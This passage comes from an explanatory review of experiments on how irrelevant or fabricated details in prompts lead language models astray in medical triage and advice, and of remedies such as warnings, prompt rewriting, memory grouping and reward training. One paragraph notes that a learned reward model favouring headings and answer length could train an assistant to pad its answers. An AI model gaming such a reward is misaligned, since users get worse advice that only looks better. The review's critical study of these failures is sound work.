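Other experiments add a false detail to the vignette. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 vignettes that each contained one fabricated laboratory test, sign or medical condition. They counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the fabrication. Failure rates ranged from 50% to 82% across six models and three settings. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 53% in its ordinary setting, and a warning in the prompt reduced it. In a follow-up by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs.

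In the Mount Sinai experiment, the 50% to 82% range measures how often models elaborated on invented medical details, not how often they made wrong decisions. A model that explains an invented syndrome has produced false medical information, but it may still recommend the right treatment for the patient's other symptoms. The finding is therefore narrower than the claim in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that a single misleading phrase can lead to a confident but entirely wrong answer.

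It also isn't a rate of salience bias, because an invented test result would be strong evidence if it were true, as would the engineer's invented report about the pump, whereas the candy deserves no weight even if the story about it is true.

Medical knowledge can't show a model that a particular patient never had a scan, but it could help the model notice that a named syndrome doesn't exist or that a supposed guideline contradicts standard practice. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) mostly test whether models notice falsehoods of the second kind. They collected 10,932 medical questions and generated false sentences supporting the wrong answers, such as an invented treatment threshold or an invented exception to a rule. Some sentences were attributed to a guideline or discharge note, others to the patient, and others had no stated source.

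Across 11 set-ups, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the prompt included one false sentence. Of the answers that were initially correct, 51.5% became wrong, and most of these switched to the answer the false sentence supported. Sentences that claimed authority succeeded 69.5% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high reasoning setting was more accurate than GPT-5.4 on the original questions (83.5% against 81.3%), but false sentences changed 65.0% of its correct answers, compared with 36.1% of GPT-5.4's.

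These models had just answered the questions correctly, so their failures are harder to excuse than accepting an invented scan. Some of the changed answers may not have been mistakes, though, because the sentence about an exception may sometimes have made the case a real exception. Clinicians and clinical researchers who reviewed a sample agreed that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of cases.

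A second version of the test gave each model a true sentence supporting the correct answer and false sentences supporting each of the other answers. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as with no added sentences. But 18.7% of the originally correct answers became wrong, while some originally wrong answers became correct. Some of these changes would probably have occurred on a simple rerun. A system that retrieves several sources may still be safer than one that relies on a single false source.

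*MedMisBench* has five kinds of false content. The closest to salience bias is "spurious anchoring", which uses prominent but irrelevant facts. Even there, the added sentence is an argument for a wrong answer, so the benchmark's headline figures don't measure the harm from details that merely happen to be in a patient's notes. The clinical panel found potential for serious harm in 38.2% of the cases it reviewed, which is a reason to worry about credulity, however it relates to salience.

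### A friend's opinion and ChatGPT Health

Most of these experiments tested models through a programming interface. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) instead tested a consumer product in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on their symptoms, in January 2026, and the researchers tested it within days. To triage each case, meaning to decide how urgently the person needed care, the product had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

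The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and tested each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting care, and whether the message included someone's opinion, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In half of the vignettes, only one level of urgency was correct. In the other half, which the researchers call edge cases, two neighbouring levels were both acceptable.

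In the edge cases, the advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses without an opinion and in 32 of 240 with one, a rise from 3.3% to 13.3%. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. Calculated directly from the totals, the ratio is smaller:

(32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232) ≈ 4.5

The larger figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses within each vignette. Such a model gives a higher ratio when a few vignettes account for most of the shifts. Both figures describe the same rise of 10 percentage points.

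The data don't establish the abstract's claim that the advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends minimized symptoms. The added opinions included false alarms as well as reassurance. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and eight of the 40 occurred without any opinion. To show that reassurance delays care, the researchers would need to report the shifts for reassuring opinions separately. Of the 32 shifts with an opinion, 30 stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable.

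The opinions had no significant effect in the clear cases, but the product may still have given them some weight there. A small change in its assessment could change the level it chose in a close case but not in a clear one, just as a small shift in probability may not show up in an arithmetic score. A friend who has seen the patient may also know something useful, so giving the opinion a little weight in a close case isn't plainly wrong.

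A later experiment found a much larger effect in a clear emergency. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two other models on the original prompts for a patient with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight versions without an opinion, but in only one of the eight that included an opinion. For an asthma attack, the count fell from five to two. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. The eight versions of each case differ only in details such as race and sex, and each ran once, so the strong evidence is limited to one case and says little about emergencies in general.

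Normal test results had an even larger effect on ChatGPT Health. In one vignette about a patient with thoughts of suicide, all 16 responses came with a crisis-line banner when the vignette contained only the patient's account, but none did when it also included normal blood tests. Normal blood tests are no reason to withhold a crisis line, so this looks like the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts reduce the weight given to strong evidence. However, the banner may depend on separate software, and it was erratic in other ways. It never appeared in ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

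### What counts as a missed emergency

The better-known result of the ChatGPT Health test is that in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the product recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of an immediate trip to the emergency department. These responses came from only four vignettes, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate test of stroke and three other textbook emergencies, the product missed none.

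Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the basic version of the same four vignettes. With the original prompt, which requires a one-letter answer, the models missed 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as messages a patient might send and let the models answer in prose, they missed 50%. With the same messages and a one-letter answer, they missed 21%.

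The 50% figure makes the prose answers look worse than they were. In every supposed miss, the model told the patient to be seen soon, typically the same day, and the judges matched this to the 24-to-48-hour option. Many answers also told the patient to go straight to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe. The format can also have the opposite effect. On an asthma case that the researchers wrote themselves, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

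This problem affects paired comparisons less because both prompts ask for the answer in the same format, so the letter format alone can't explain the fall from eight recommendations to one in Claude Opus 4.6. But the format may change the size of the effect. A model that could write "go now if your ketones are high" might keep that advice whatever the friend said, or it might drop the warning, and we can't tell which from a single-letter answer.

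### How realistic the cases are

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tested whether medical models withstand changes to their prompts. For each study, they asked whether a practising clinician could plausibly put its questions to a model in routine work. Eleven studies met this standard, three met it in part and 19 did not.

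The 19 include MedDistractQA, the small-talk experiment, MedPerturb and the study of fabricated details by Omar, Sorin and colleagues. The most common objection, which applied to 15 of the 19, was that the test depended on an intention to mislead. The objection to MedPerturb was that the researchers had swapped the patient's gender.

This is a fair criticism of MedDistractQA, which itself calls the added sentences "comically irrelevant". A doctor is unlikely to record that the patient's aunt has a friend who carries candy. The criticism is less convincing for the small-talk experiment, which received the same label although its sentences were ordinary remarks that deceived nobody. That experiment is artificial because it places a remark after every sentence. The objection to MedPerturb misses the purpose of a paired test. Swapping a patient's gender is artificial, but men and women do come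 to clinics with the same complaint, and the swap shows whether a model treats them alike.

Two physicians made these judgments, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge were somewhat subjective. One of the 11 studies rated as plausible was Chang and colleagues' own. Their search ended in September 2025, so it doesn't cover *MedMisBench* or the test of ChatGPT Health. Their standard also concerns questions from clinicians, whereas many newer products take questions directly from patients, who may well include a friend's opinion or write entirely in capitals.

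The test is implausible, but if one sentence about candy can change a diagnosis, developers have reason to look for more ordinary sentences that do the same. However, the 17.9-point loss can't be used to predict how many patients would be misdiagnosed, because that would require knowing how often real notes contain such a remark, how often it matches a plausible wrong diagnosis, and how often a clinician would catch the mistake.

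Real records would be a better starting point than invented remarks. Researchers could ask several clinicians to mark the lines in a record that have no bearing on a particular decision, then compare a model's advice with and without those lines. The full prompt would be exactly what a hospital system might supply. If the clinicians disagreed about a line, its relevance would be a matter of judgment, and a model that gave it some weight wouldn't automatically be wrong.

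## Trials of remedies and what they mean for decision support

To make models give irrelevant details less weight, researchers have tried telling the model to ignore them, removing them from the prompt, training the model differently, and asking for the answer in another form. Each remedy may also make the model give relevant details less weight, so a trial is most useful when it measures both effects.

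### Telling the model to ignore irrelevant material

The cheapest remedy is one more sentence. Shi and colleagues put "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" in front of the GSM-IC problems, and code-davinci-002's accuracy with step-by-step prompting rose from 72.4% to 77.8%. A simple measure of success is how much of the damage a remedy undoes:

share of loss recovered = (score with remedy − score with distractor) ÷ (score without distractor − score with distractor)

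The model solved 95% of the problems when they had no distractor, so the sentence recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost to the distractors, or about 24%. On two collections of ordinary arithmetic problems, adding the sentence changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points in either direction. It also raised scores by 1 to 2.6 points on questions about football reports, where the irrelevant text was part of the original passage.

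Showing the model a solved problem with an irrelevant sentence in it ("Liz has 4 peaches") worked about as well, raising accuracy to 76.8%. Using the example and the instruction together gave 78.1%, so the two seem to have much the same effect. Using four solved examples instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But with the instruction included, it lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6% on GSM-IC problems that needed more than two steps.

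Vishwanath and colleagues told models to ignore irrelevant information in MedDistractQA and found no significant effect (p = 0.341). If the instruction did nothing, a difference at least that large would still turn up about a third of the time. The instruction clearly didn't solve the problem, though this result doesn't prove it was useless.

The most likely reason the results differ is that such an instruction only helps if the model can tell which details are irrelevant. Once prompted to check, a model can probably tell that a neighbor's shampoo has nothing to do with the price of soap. But GPT-4o treated some of the remarks in MedDistractQA as clues, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant details gives a model no reason to ignore those. The studies also used different models, and the stronger ones in the medical study lost only about 4 points to the distractors, which left little for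 an instruction to recover. Testing the same instruction on one model with both kinds of distractor would help separate these explanations.

A warning worked better against invented medical details. When Omar and colleagues used a prompt designed to reduce false statements, the share of answers that elaborated on the fabricated detail fell from 66% to 44% on average, and from 53% to 23% for GPT-4o. This instruction is sometimes easier to follow because a model may detect that a named syndrome doesn't exist. But all 300 vignettes contained a fabrication, so the trial can't show whether the warning also made models treat rare but genuine findings as doubtful. Omar and colleagues also tried setting the temperature to 0, so that the software always picks the most probable token. This made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors come from the model's probabilities rather than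 from random sampling.

An instruction to ignore something can also overshoot. In the study of multiple estimates mentioned in the section on anchoring, Jhang tested hindsight by asking models how likely an everyday outcome was. In separate calls, Jhang first told them that the outcome had happened, then instructed them to set this aside and judge from the situation alone. A model that did so perfectly would give the same probability both times, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two reasoning levels) gave lower probabilities on average when they knew the outcome. The confidence intervals for the change were all below zero, with their upper ends between 0.3 and 2.4 points below it. Jhang doesn't identify the cause. The models may have lowered their estimates too far while trying to compensate for information they couldn't forget.

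### Taking details out before the model answers

One remedy is to remove irrelevant details from the prompt so that the model can't overweight them when it answers. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar of Meta had a model first rewrite the prompt, keeping only the useful parts, and then answer from the rewritten version alone.

One problem says that Megan has 5 pieces of candy, that Mary has three times as many and then gets 10 more, and that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B-chat used the 1,000 books in an equation and answered that Mary has 328 pieces of candy. When it rewrote the problem first, it left out Max and then gave the correct answer, 25. Rewriting problems first raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on GSM-IC problems with on-topic distractors.

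Rewriting worked better on prompts that contained opinions. When users added remarks such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure", the model answered 62.8% of factual questions correctly. With rewriting it answered 80.3% correctly, compared with 82.0% when the prompts contained no opinion. By the formula above, rewriting recovered 91% of the loss.

However, some of the users' suggestions were right, and the model did better with those than with no suggestion at all. Rewriting removed that benefit along with the harm. If users are usually right, removing their opinions could lower overall accuracy.

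The method also needs an extra run of the model for every question, and the designer has to know what to remove. Weston and Sukhbaatar used one rewriting prompt that targeted opinions and another that targeted irrelevant text, so each addressed a fault they already knew about. If the rewrite deletes something important, the model can't recover it. The researchers describe a version that keeps the original text next to the rewrite, but this puts the irrelevant details back in the prompt.

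Rewriting also relies on a language model to recognize irrelevant text, which language models do unreliably. Lee and colleagues tried three more elaborate methods on NoisyBench: revising the prompt repeatedly, keeping notes in an external memory, and organizing the context into a playbook. None helped much. The methods often removed only some of the noise, and sometimes removed information the task needed.

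### Filtering and grouping memories

Researchers have tried the most varied remedies on over-personalization, perhaps because the memories are already separate items that software can sort or drop. Hu and colleagues tested five methods that act after memories are retrieved and before the model answers. Three have a model assess whether each memory is relevant, and two condense the memories into a shorter text. With GPT-4o-mini, the stronger methods improved the *OP-Bench* score by up to 20.0%, but often lowered the score on a separate test of using memories well, by up to 8.5%. The gentler methods left that second score about the same but improved the *OP-Bench* score by at most 6.7%. The *OP-Bench* score also covers repetition and sycophancy, so these figures don't measure irrelevant details alone.

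Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every memory and changed only the layout, grouping memories under headings such as "Health" and "Finance" instead of giving the model one long list. A language model sorted the memories under 11 fixed headings, and in the best version it could add new ones if several memories needed them. The researchers tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, on PersistBench.

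Grouping memories under flexible headings lowered the share of items in which models used irrelevant memories by 8.8 percentage points on average and helped all seven models. Fixed headings lowered it by 5.7 points, and a two-level tree of headings lowered it by 4.2. Preparing both the grouped and the tree versions for 500 sets of memories cost between $0.35 and $6.11, depending on the model.

The trial also included other remedies on the same items. These are the averages, with flexible headings in the rows marked "grouped":

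| Treatment | Used irrelevant memories (% of items) | Failed to use helpful ones (% of items) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56.2 | 23.3 |
| Grouped | 47.4 | 20.7 |
| Plain list, prompt based on the grading criteria | 42.6 | 22.0 |
| Plain list, restrictive prompt | 28.1 | 31.6 |
| Grouped, restrictive prompt | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Only memories similar to the question | 24.4 | 71.3 |

A restrictive prompt, which told the model to ignore memories unless the task clearly needed them, had a much larger effect than grouping. It halved the first kind of failure but made the second kind more common. The similarity filter was slightly better at keeping irrelevant memories out, but only because it also kept out most of the helpful ones. A helpful memory often shares few words or themes with the question, as when a nut allergy matters to a question about a picnic.

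Suppose that half of a user's requests call for a memory. The restrictive prompt prevents 28.1 uses of an irrelevant memory for every 8.3 cases it adds of neglecting a helpful one. It is therefore an improvement unless neglecting a helpful memory is more than 3.4 times as bad as using an irrelevant one. The filter prevents 31.8 uses of an irrelevant memory but adds 48.0 cases of neglecting a helpful one, so it is worth having only if using an irrelevant memory is at least 1.5 times as bad as neglecting a helpful one. In a medical assistant, neglecting a helpful memory is more likely to be the worse error.

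The benefit of grouping may be smaller than it looks. PersistBench searched for items that made models fail when the memories came as a plain list, so almost any change of layout would probably lower the failure rate on such items. Hannoon and colleagues could have tested this by sorting the memories into arbitrary groups under meaningless headings, but none of their comparisons did so. The prompt based on the grading criteria has a similar advantage, since it describes what the judge will look for. The items also contained at most 16 memories, far fewer than an assistant may store after a year of use.

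### Asking the users themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a trial with real users, who, unlike invented ones, can say whether they wanted a memory in the answer. Participants supplied recent questions and memories from their own ChatGPT accounts, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answered each question with and without the memories. The researchers kept 821 comparisons from 87 people.

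| Instruction about memories | Preferred answer with memories (%) | Preferred answer without (%) | No preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only if they would clearly improve the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use where relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

Instructing the model to use memories sparingly helped, but even with the most cautious instruction, answers with memories did only slightly better than answers without them. The researchers had chosen pairs of answers that differed substantially because of the memories, so the results don't describe everyday questions for which memory changes little.

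The study also trained a small statistical model to predict which answer a person would prefer. A developer could use these predictions as a reward in training. The model was right 72.8% of the time on pairs with a clear preference, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memories. But its predictions depended more on the number of headings and the length of the answer than on the relevance of the memories. Training an assistant with this reward might therefore produce longer answers with more headings rather than better judgment about what to leave out.

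### Seven techniques on the same questions

Trials of single remedies are hard to compare because each uses its own models and questions. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, tested seven techniques under common conditions, on up to nine models with as many as 111 billion parameters:

| Technique | What it changes | Cost to prepare | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | High | Low |
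| Prompt selection | The instructions, chosen from 12 versions | Low | Medium |
| Multi-agent checking | Adds calls that judge relevance and check the answer | None | High |
| Switching off attention heads that favor the context | The model's computation | High | Low |
| Switching off attention heads that favor training knowledge | The model's computation | High | Low |
| COIECD | How software picks the next token | Medium | Medium |
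| ACD | How software picks the next token | None | Medium |

COIECD and ACD resemble a paired-prompt test that runs during every answer. Both compute the next token's probabilities with and without the context, then combine the two. ACD weights them by the model's uncertainty, so that an unhelpful passage has less influence. COIECD checks for conflicts between the passage and the model's own knowledge, and is meant to make the model follow the passage when it finds one.

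The questions came with a helpful passage, a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge or the usual answer, or an irrelevant one. When the passage was irrelevant, a model scored a point only if it gave the same answer as without the passage, whether or not that answer was right. This scoring matches the definition of irrelevance used for the washing machine, and doesn't credit a technique for improving answers in other ways.

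No technique did best overall. On the two more realistic sets of questions, the average gains across all kinds of passage were close to zero. ACD made models better at disregarding irrelevant passages but worse at following passages that contradicted them. Switching off the heads that favor training knowledge had the opposite effect. Multi-agent checking clearly helped with irrelevant passages but did little for the others, and it required several extra calls. Hagström and colleagues suggest choosing a technique by the fault one expects, such as using ACD when a search system often returns irrelevant text. This is sensible if the developer knows how the search system fails, but if the system sometimes returns irrelevant text and sometimes an important correction, the model has to be able to disregard the first and follow the second.

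Simple test questions made several techniques look better than they are. Three of the seven techniques brought every model to a perfect score on short invented contradictions, such as a false statement of somebody's citizenship. None did so on passages from Wikipedia and fact-checking sources. The fact-checking set provides almost no evidence about irrelevant passages, since only about 17 of its 4,302 items (0.4%) had one. The best evidence comes from the Wikipedia questions, where the irrelevant passage was whichever paragraph of the same article looked most relevant among those without the answer.

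### Training models to find the helpful material

Lee and colleagues trained models on NoisyInstruct, a collection of questions that come alone, with a helpful hint, with a distractor, or with both. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked answers, with two versions of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. One version rewarded only a correct final answer. The other, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), also rewarded the model for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful information in a marked part of its reasoning. A judge model compared that part with the true hint.

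These are the NoisyBench averages for Qwen3-4B, a small open model:

| Treatment | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Prompting | 34.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reward for the right answer | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Same reward plus RARE | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The paper reports 55.5 for RARE with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.6. The gain over the untreated model is therefore about 9 points instead of the reported 20.

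Supervised fine-tuning did serious harm, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model losing skills it had before. Rewarding right answers helped, and together with hard negatives it accounts for 6.9 of the 8.8 points gained. RARE added the other 1.9. The idea behind RARE is still good, because a model can reach the right answer from memory or by luck without using the useful passage, and a reward for the answer alone would be the same either way. The share of reasoning that followed a distractor also fell during training with RARE.

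The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. First, every score in the table comes from prompts with distractors. If training made the model better at answering questions in general, these scores would rise even if distractors did as much damage as before. On competition mathematics with hard negatives, the score rose from 14.4 to 27.2 with the ordinary reward, and practice at solving problems could explain much of that. Testing the trained models on clean prompts would show how much. Second, the researchers made the training distractors by the same procedure as the hard negatives in the test. They checked that no examples overlapped, but the model may have learned to recognize that style of distractor.

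The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained less. RARE raised its score with hard negatives from 41.6 to 44.4, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 27.5.

Training a model on medical text evidently doesn't guarantee that it will ignore irrelevant details. Vishwanath and colleagues found no significant overall difference in resistance to distraction between models with and without this training. Of two medical models built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Meerkat resisted distraction better than the original, while UltraMedical seemed slightly worse.

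### Asking for more than one answer

People sometimes make better estimates if they produce several and average them. Jhang asked models for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. The effect on anchoring depended on the model. When a random-number generator supplied the anchor, the anchoring index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b. These are descriptive averages, and the planned statistical tests did not confirm a general reduction in bias.

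Jhang registered 45 tests in advance across five set-ups, and 11 confirmed an effect in some direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set for practical importance, and it was harmful. In that test, gpt-oss-120b had learned that an outcome had happened and should have given it a probability near 100%, but giving five estimates increased its error by 10.7 points. The same change made Claude Sonnet 5.5 slightly more accurate.

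In a follow-up experiment, asking for weights increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Using those weights instead of a plain average, on the same five estimates, changed the errors by less than 0.1 point, so the increase came from the request itself. In a pilot with only four problems for each format, GPT-4o mini's average error fell from 10.9 to 6.4 points when it had to spell out how the evidence should change a probability, and rose to 19.3 when it was asked for five unordered estimates.

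Five estimates in one reply aren't independent, since the model reads each one before writing the next. Shi and colleagues instead drew 20 answers to each GSM-IC problem in separate runs and took the most common one. This raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1% but used about 20 times as much compute.

Voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose there are only two answers and the distractor lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 60% in each run. A vote over 20 runs is then right about 81% of the time. If a stronger distractor lowers the chance to 40%, the vote is right only about 19% of the time, which is worse than a single run. All 20 runs read the same irrelevant sentence, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the sentence had no effect.

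### How to test a decision-support system

None of these remedies is reliable enough to adopt based only on published average results. Anyone who uses a model for grounded decision support, such as advice based on a patient record, needs to test it on their own cases.

A clinic whose system reads a patient's record and recommends how soon to see them could test it on 200 past cases. It would run each case four times in separate sessions: twice unchanged, once with an irrelevant detail added, and once with a relevant detail added. Clinicians would choose the details and agree on what counts as a changed answer beforehand. The irrelevant details should be the kind found in real records, such as a remark about a holiday or a line from an old administrative note. The test should include the search step and any stored memories, because an added sentence may also change which documents the system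 retrieves.

Suppose 30 of the 200 recommendations change when the record includes the irrelevant detail. That is 15%, but it isn't the effect of the detail, because some answers change whenever the system runs again. If 12 of 200 change on the plain rerun, the excess is

30 ÷ 200 − 12 ÷ 200 = 15% − 6% = 9 percentage points

An approximate 95% confidence interval, treating the two counts as independent, is

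9 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) ≈ 9 ± 6

So the true excess is probably between 3 and 15 points. Because both counts come from the same cases, a paired calculation would usually give a somewhat narrower range.

The 9 points correspond to 18 recommendations, but the test can't show which 18 of the 30 they were. To find out, the clinic could run the 30 cases another 20 times with the detail and 20 times without it. It should also check the direction of the changes, because 18 extra changes towards later appointments would worry a clinic more than nine in each direction.

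Some of the excess may come from adding any text at all, since even gibberish and extra spaces change some answers. Another run with a neutral sentence of the same length would measure this. If 20 of 200 recommendations change with the neutral sentence, only 5 of the 9 points depend on the content of the irrelevant detail. The other 4 points are still a fault, but removing eye-catching details won't fix it.

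The test includes relevant details to catch a system that ignores every added detail. Such a system would have an excess of zero in the first part of the test but would be dangerous to use. Suppose the clinic adds a decisive fact, such as a severe drug allergy or sudden chest pain, to 200 cases where it ought to change the recommendation. The system responds correctly in 190 cases before a remedy and 170 afterwards. If the same remedy cuts the excess from irrelevant details from 9 points to 3, it prevents 6 mistaken changes per 100 irrelevant details but causes 10 more missed warnings per 100 decisive ones. The clinic can then weigh how often each kind of detail occurs and how much harm each mistake does.

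Even if none of 200 answers changed, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is a lot of patients for a busy hospital. The result also applies only to the model and set-up tested, so an update requires a new test.

Recommendations from a fixed list are easy to compare, but free text needs a judge, and automatic judges may have the same bias that the trial is testing for. In the trial with real users' memories, people preferred the answer with memories in 45.0% of the clear cases. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, chose it in 67.2%, and a model built to score answers chose it in 81.1%. A developer who relied on either automatic judge would conclude that personalization was working well. Human judges are also inconsistent. When ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Giving judges some pairs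 twice, without telling them, would measure this inconsistency, just as the plain rerun measures the system's own variation.

### Why a citation is not enough

Many decision-support systems cite the passages behind an answer so that a person can check them. Checking them catches invented sources and misquotations, but it doesn't show whether the system gave each passage the right weight.

In GPT-4o's answer about the drowsy man who smelled of alcohol, for example, a doctor who checked the reference to the candy would find the sentence where the model said it was. But the model mistakenly treated a fact about the aunt's friend as evidence about the patient. RARE has the same limit, since it rewards a model for finding the right passage and not for giving that passage the right weight.

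Removing the cited passage is a better check. Suppose a system puts the probability that a rash is a drug reaction at 60% and cites a line saying the patient recently started taking vitamin tablets. With that line removed, the estimate averages 40% over several runs. The line raised the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, so the model treated it as 2.25 times as likely in patients with a drug reaction as in patients with other rashes. A dermatologist can judge whether that ratio is plausible, which is much more useful than confirming that the line is in the record.

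The passages an answer doesn't cite need the same check. The model solved the problem about Maria's soap correctly without the sentence about her neighbor, but answered $96 when that sentence was included, even though it never used the number in it. So a list of citations would not have revealed the cause.

People who use an ordinary chatbot can do a rough version of this themselves. With memory turned off, they can ask the question a few times with the doubtful remark and a few times without it, starting a new conversation each time. Telling the model in the same conversation to disregard the remark is a weaker check, because the remark is still in the context.
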